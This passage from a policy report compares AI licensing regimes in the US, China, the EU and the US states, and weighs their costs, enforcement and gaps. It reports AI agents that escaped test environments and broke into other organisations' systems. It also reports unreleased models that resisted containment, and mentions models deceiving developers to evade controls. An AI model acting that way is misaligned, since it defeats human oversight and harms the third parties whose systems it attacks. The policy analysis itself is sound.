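Commerce already has staff who test AI models, at CAISI, and an office that issues export licences. It also showed in June that it can act within days. But its job is to promote American business, and the president can fire its secretary at will. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation to a separate body.

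The Energy Department would be the natural place to test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, because it has the national laboratories, some of the world's fastest computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. It has less obvious expertise in hacking or in how ordinary customers misuse a chatbot, and its secretary also answers to the president.

A new agency could concentrate on AI and would have no industry to promote. If it were a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could not dismiss at will, a president might find it harder to use licences to reward friends. However, Mark and Scher warn that creating an agency could take years, and it would have to compete with Commerce and the AI companies for the same few experts.

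Smith does not choose among the options, and argues that expertise, money and above all speed matter more than where the agency sits in government. The events of 2026 are a reason to give independence more weight than he did. Congress could give the power to Commerce first, because Commerce could begin work soonest, and set a date in the law for moving it to an independent commission. Energy's laboratories could run the classified tests under either arrangement.

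### Why NIST could not issue the licence

Even if Congress chose Commerce, NIST could not issue the licences under its present powers. Mark and Scher explain that its governing statute lets it develop standards and support voluntary commitments, but not enforce those standards or penalise anyone who ignores them. Trump's June order gave NIST only a small role. The agencies designing the framework had to consult Commerce through NIST's director, while the NSA decided which models were covered.

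The Fable case also showed how little weight NIST's tests carry by themselves. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Lutnick held the power to restrict the model, and nothing required him to follow CAISI's opinion or explain why he disagreed.

Congress could turn NIST into a regulator by giving it the power to refuse applications and punish violations. It would then need inspectors, lawyers and people to run hearings. The bigger problem might be losing companies' trust. Developers can show NIST unfinished work and admit problems partly because it can't punish them, and they would probably share less with an agency that could take away their licence.

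It would make more sense for NIST to write the test methods, CAISI to run the tests, and a separate office to decide on the licence. The law could require that office to publish CAISI's conclusion, apart from any secrets, and to give written reasons whenever it did not follow that conclusion. Tamarack could then use CAISI's findings to appeal an unjustified refusal, and the public could see when officials had approved a model that failed the tests.

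## Assessment as a condition of market access in China, the EU and US states

Several governments already make assessment part of bringing an AI model to market. Suppose Tamarack, an AI developer, wants to offer its chatbot in Shanghai, Paris and Chicago. China would require the company to pass a safety assessment and wait for approval before launching. The European Union would require an assessment but not approval. Illinois would require Tamarack to publish its own safety rules and, from 2028, hire an auditor to check that it follows them.

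| Question | China | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show? | That its training data and answers mostly avoid 31 listed risks | That it has tested the model and reduced serious risks | That it has a safety framework and follows it |
| To whom? | The internet regulator, before launch | The European Commission's AI Office | The public and a state agency |
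| Against which standard? | A national standard with numerical pass marks | General legal duties, usually met through a code of practice | The developer's own framework |
| Do outsiders test? | Officials may, and the company can hire an assessor | Usually, if the company signed the code | Not necessarily, but Illinois will require an audit |
| What follows from failure? | No lawful public launch | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and large fines | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

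### China's filing system

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a security assessment and a government filing for any generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The rules do not cover models used only internally, so a company could run an unapproved model in a Chinese laboratory.

China's "filing" system works much more like a licence than a registration, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews each application before accepting it. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials themselves also tested companies' models, asking many questions about politically sensitive subjects. The regulator said that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The system can therefore handle hundreds of applications, but the total does not show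 how many applicants failed or gave up.

The technical standard came first from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it sets out how to do the assessment that the 2023 rules require. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) tells providers to submit an assessment report when they file. A national standard followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main pass marks:

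| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
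| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so Tamarack could not make a failing model pass by putting a filter between it and the customer.

The requirement in the last row is a good idea that most Western proposals lack. Without it, a model could pass by refusing everything. The questions that a model must not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A US licence could apply the same principle by testing whether models answer harmless questions about biology or computer security.

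But the standard mostly tests content. Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and, for services such as medical advice, inaccurate answers. The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with 50 or more on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks (at least 850 in total) and 20 or more on each of the other 14 (at least 280 in total).

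The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A catch-all for other illegal content might cover instructions for a weapon, but no rule sets how many questions must be about them. In one sentence in 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to that sentence, and the main requirements of the 2025 standard omit it. A model with Tamarack's hypothetical uplift on biological weapons could therefore pass easily.

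The pass marks are also less strict than they appear. The company writes its own question bank, so it can choose easy questions. It passes if its measured rate meets the threshold, with no allowance for chance. If Tamarack's model refused 285 of 300 dangerous questions, it would score exactly 95 per cent, though its true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 92 per cent. A 10 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers but would be far too high for questions about pathogens.

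Falling short of a requirement does not automatically end an application either. Under the 2024 document, the company or an outside assessor judges each requirement separately. If the model does not meet one, the company can explain what else it has done or how it plans to comply, and the overall conclusion is then that Tamarack "partially" meets the requirements. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. The regulator then decides whether partial compliance is enough. If a company launches anyway, officials can order corrections and suspend the service under the 2023 rules.

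The Standardization Administration of China classes the 2025 standard as recommended, not mandatory, but it matters because it supports the filing that companies must make. The arrangement is close to a US agency granting licences on the basis of the AI RMF, except that the Chinese standard includes numerical requirements. Companies that would have to meet those requirements, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. CSET, which translated it, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

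### The EU's duties for powerful models

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence for a general-purpose model, but since August 2025 it has put extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Tamarack's model took 30 times that many operations to train. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it would cross it.

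Tamarack would then have four main duties, though the Act sets no pass mark for any of them. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model against theft and attack.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. A company that does not sign the code still has the four duties, but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves.

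The code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.
- The company looked early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

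The first exception avoids a lot of duplicated work. The second is more worrying, because good evaluators are scarce and the company judges who is suitable. It resembles the waivers GAO criticised in the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme. If a licensing body assigned the evaluators itself, the company would no longer make that judgment.

The Commission can do much more after a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a request can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

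These powers are similar to the suspension in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commission can act before a catastrophe is imminent, and restrictions under the AI Act do not lapse after 45 days.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

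The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test met that description once the agent attacked somebody else's server. If the companies won that argument, the EU would have little power over some of the most alarming incidents of 2026. Requiring a licence from the start of training would avoid this problem.

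### The stricter procedure for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has a tougher entry procedure for hiring software than for the most powerful models. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with AI that helps decide who gets a loan or a university place. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark, which is also used on toys, on the product.

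The assessment is a condition of sale, but for most of these uses the provider carries it out itself. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

In 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement under which most of these rules would start by 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposed delay did not cover Tamarack's duties as a model developer.

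### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are nearly identical. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

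All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes such as hacking that a model commits without human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

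The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it reviews the evidence before release or extensive internal use. Tamarack could choose a very high threshold and still comply. When it released a model, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It could presumably report that none were.

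None of the laws makes NIST's framework compulsory. New York, Illinois and California require developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The AI RMF would fit that description, but so would many other documents. The Texas law gives the framework somewhat more force by offering a legal defence to companies that follow it.

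NIST could matter more through a clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal text is at least about as demanding and requires both incident reports and independent audits. The AI RMF requires neither, so it could not qualify. New York has a similar clause that applies only to incident reports.

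New York and Illinois also make it illegal for a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because Tamarack would not have to show that its model was safe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. In Illinois, failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

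### The audit that only Illinois requires

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Supporters of the other two laws also wanted this requirement, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither state adopted it.

A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it becomes a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of what the company has published and to anything else the auditor reasonably needs. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish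 a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

These terms are sensible and answer several of the complaints about the White House accord. But the auditor checks whether Tamarack has complied with the law, which mostly means whether it wrote the required framework and followed it. The auditor does not have to test the model. If Tamarack's framework allowed 15 percentage points of uplift on biological weapons, and the company measured 13 and released the model, an accurate audit could still find no violations. The audit has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although the auditor would catch a company that quietly ignored its own limits.

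A bad audit would not stop a release either. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with $5 billion in annual revenue earns in less than two hours, and up to $3 million for each later one.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. That seems too pessimistic, since organisations such as METR already do similar reviews, but there are few of them. Illinois has given the market about 18 months to grow, and only a handful of companies will need audits.

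### Early results

Only California's law has been in force for long, so there is little evidence yet on whether any of the three laws makes AI safer. The approach has spread, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

In its October 2026 report, AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger against tests written into a statute than against licensing, since a licensing agency could update its tests without a new law.

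*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of its authors joined Anthropic or the California office that receives incident reports after doing this work.

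The concern about incidents looks well founded, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. In the New York and Illinois laws, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in all three states when lives are in imminent danger.

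Claude's unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January 2026 apparently injured nobody, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it need not report a similar case. The states would then not hear about the near misses that *Certified Safe* proposed including in its database, which can warn a regulator before anyone is hurt. New York could fix part of this without a new law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the state's financial regulator, which runs the scheme, may consider additional reporting requirements.

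## Costs, competition and the models a licence would miss

China requires developers to get permission before they launch a public chatbot, while the EU and the US states do not. Critics of licensing think the United States should not adopt such a requirement. They argue that it would burden the developers who comply and fail to cover many of the models that matter.

### The case that licensing can't work

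Less than a month after Altman's Senate testimony, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) responded in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that people with bad intentions can ignore a licensing law. The government would have to find them, perhaps by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power. But training keeps getting cheaper, and the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

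Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best openly available language models of mid-2023, would cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore depends on a cheap supplier, but many companies could afford even $2.3 million.

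As costs fell, governments would have to watch smaller customers in more countries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but say it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

They also think it would do harm. If thousands of apps relied on a few licensed models, one security flaw could affect all of them, and a job applicant whom one model rated badly might get rejected everywhere. They would prefer a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits to build and test the best models.

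The complaint that a licence would keep competitors out is in some tension with the complaint that nobody could enforce it, because an unenforceable licence would not keep many out. Both could still be true if honest small developers gave up while criminals and foreign companies carried on.

On enforcement, *Certified Safe* replies that a frontier developer needs new approvals regularly, since newer models overtake its old ones every year. If the agency caught Tamarack cheating, it could examine the company's next application more slowly and strictly. That gives a company that plans to keep selling models in the United States a strong incentive not to cheat, but it has no effect on anyone who never applies.

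### Could a government run it?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a licensing scheme is practical. One difficulty is writing a standard for a product with no particular purpose. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but nobody knows everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

This is a serious problem for a licence as broad as the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but it matters less for a licence limited to a few dangerous capabilities. Testers can measure whether a model helps people grow a pathogen without knowing whether Tamarack will market it as a tutor or a coding assistant.

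Updates are another difficulty. The FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, has explored approving some future updates in advance. An AI agency could do the same for Tamarack's routine safety fixes. But the FDA's plan would not cover a change such as using the device on a different group of patients, and people find new uses for a general-purpose model all the time.

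In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add that AI is hard to define as a product and that its harms are deeply uncertain.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of Guha and colleagues' work, favours incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight. Officials could then learn about risks and check companies' claims without a huge increase in staff. This approach is close to what Illinois has chosen and would be cheaper than licensing, but it would not stop a model from being released.

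### What approval costs in other industries

The best figures on the cost of licensing come from industries that already need approval. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 new medicines, which found that the median cost of bringing one to market was $1.141 billion. Most of this figure is a poor guide to the cost of licensing AI, because it covers all research and development, much of which a company would pay for even without the FDA. Clinical trials can also take up to ten years, while testers can repeat many experiments on a model in a day.

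The time the regulator takes to decide is a better comparison. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, partly because regulators and companies gained experience. But Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the FDA may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence.

Even 11 months would be far too long for AI. It is less than 5 per cent of a drug patent's 20-year term, but it could be nearly all the time Tamarack's model spends at the frontier. *Certified Safe* therefore lists the effect of delay on American leadership in AI among its hardest problems. It proposes planning the tests while the model trains, which might save time.

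Nuclear power is the example that most worries opponents of licensing. Approval rules added time and cost to American reactors, and the industry declined. *Certified Safe* notes that the rules may not fully explain the decline, because electricity generation as a whole also stagnated. The case is a good warning about delay, but it can't be used to estimate what an AI licence would cost.

An AI agency would also need staff. The FAA has more than 1,400 people certifying aircraft, including engineers, inspectors and test pilots. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, but the FDA oversees about 30,000 products and 40,000 sites. An AI agency that handled 30 models a year would need far less money. Hiring could be harder, because only about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates work in government.

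### Rules that only large companies can afford

Suppose a licence application costs $20 million in tests, paperwork and staff time. A company that spends $1 billion on training would pay an extra 2 per cent, while a newcomer that spends $100 million would pay an extra 20 per cent. The newcomer would also have less money to cover its expenses while it waited for a decision.

Leading companies might welcome a licence because it would hurt their rivals more than it would hurt them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the industry's 2023 lobbying for a licence as regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues cite a study that found that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

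*Certified Safe* argues that this problem is fairly easy to solve. A high threshold exempts most small companies, and those that reach the frontier are usually rich by then. Investors valued xAI at $24 billion in May 2024, about a year after Elon Musk founded it.

The agency could also subsidise newcomers with fees from large developers. Paying $15 million towards each of four newcomers' applications a year would cost $60 million, or $12 million for each of five large developers. The FDA gets more than half of its budget for medical products from company fees. But an agency that depends on the largest developers for its income has a reason to keep them happy, so Congress should probably set the fees itself.

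The companies' later behaviour does not fit the capture theory neatly. OpenAI stopped asking for a licence, which is odd if it wanted one mainly to hinder competitors. Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold that it expects to affect itself more than most, although it would also affect smaller companies. The companies' motives are a good reason to look closely at who pays, but whether the public needs protection from dangerous models is a separate question.

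### Models that anyone can download

A US licence would bind Tamarack but not Zhipu, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Koonin argues that no single country can limit which AI capabilities exist, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale.

A November 2026 report by the chairs of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee describes how quickly this has become a problem. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

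The chairs conclude that Chinese models no longer trail safely by six months in hacking. But the gap in their own example is five months, only slightly shorter. Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. More importantly, a model five months behind the best can now do serious damage. If this example is typical, holding back an American model gains months rather than the few years that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for.

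Attackers already use such models. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the chairs cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Ordinary businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so sales figures would not show this use. Airbnb says most of its AI activity runs on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

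The chairs make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", systematic testing of Chinese models, and an American programme to build open-weight models.

Replacing models takes time. DoorDash estimated six months for one it had built into a larger system. To warn about cost, the chairs point to the $5 billion programme that Congress funded to remove Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because people can rename it and build it into other products. The bans would also do little about misuse, since criminals can use a model to attack a bank without having a federal contract.

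Licensing could conflict with efforts to build American alternatives to Chinese models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes a House investigation that considered whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If the licensing agency forbade Tamarack to publish its weights, businesses would have fewer American models to download. If the agency allowed publication and later found a danger, it could not recall the copies.

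The agency could let Tamarack publish a model if it was no more dangerous than models that people could already download. This would add little risk, but American open models might then always trail Chinese ones in areas such as hacking.

A licence could somewhat slow the copying of American models. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers and replicate their abilities. Tamarack's licence could require it to verify large customers and look for such bulk collection. Tamarack would lose some sales because of the checks, its customers would give up some privacy, and determined copiers would still get some answers.

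### Models that never leave the company

A licence that applied only at release would also miss the models a company keeps for itself. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

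The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

A licence required only for release could make matters worse. If Tamarack expected a refusal, it could keep the model in its laboratory, use it to design medicines or write software, and sell the results. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

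*Certified Safe* proposes to remedy this by starting with permission to train and attaching conditions that cover internal use. The main drawback would be delay. Suppose Tamarack finishes four important models a year and must wait eight weeks before its staff can use each one. For 32 weeks of the year, they would be working with an older model than Tamarack's best. Some supporters of regulation would welcome this, because they want AI research to slow down.

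A cheaper rule would let staff use the model under strict security while the agency reviewed it, and require permission only for riskier uses, such as letting it run research without supervision. The agency would have to know what was happening inside the laboratory. *Certified Safe* considers secret internal use one of the hardest violations to detect, since a company could copy a model straight after a training run that officials had supervised. It suggests rewarding whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

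### Capabilities that become cheap

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objected that Altman's proposal to license only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities" would be especially inadequate. The objection becomes stronger as training gets cheaper.

*Certified Safe* cites two trends. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over a year, the first trend divides the cost of a given capability by about 2.8 and the second by about 1.4, so together they reduce it to about a quarter.

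According to a 2024 forecast, training a model with the capabilities then associated with 10^26 operations would cost more than $150 million that year, $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The last figure is roughly the price of three leading AI chips in 2024.

Developers can reach dangerous capabilities without a licence if the agency keeps its threshold fixed, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that this is already possible. If the agency keeps lowering the threshold, it will eventually have to regulate anyone with a few chips. If an assessment cost about $102,000, the Pentagon's estimate for a small defence contractor, it would more than double the cost of a $100,000 model.

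*Certified Safe* proposes several tiers, from a duty to report up to the full licence, with thresholds the agency can move. This would keep costs down for small developers. But a model in the lowest tier in 2030 could have abilities that needed a full licence in 2026, and reporting the model would not stop anyone from misusing it.

The case for accepting this is that other people would have had time to prepare. Software companies could use the best models to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had models as good. For biological weapons, Guha and colleagues suggest restricting the materials an attacker needs, wherever the instructions come from. In 2023, they found similar pointers on Wikipedia to the ones students had obtained from chatbots. That finding is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but controls on materials would also work against someone using a Chinese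 model or an unlicensed one.

Laboratories and their suppliers would bear much of the burden of those controls, through extra checks and slower orders. This kind of preparation would help much less against a model that escaped its developer's control, because there may be no scarce material to restrict.
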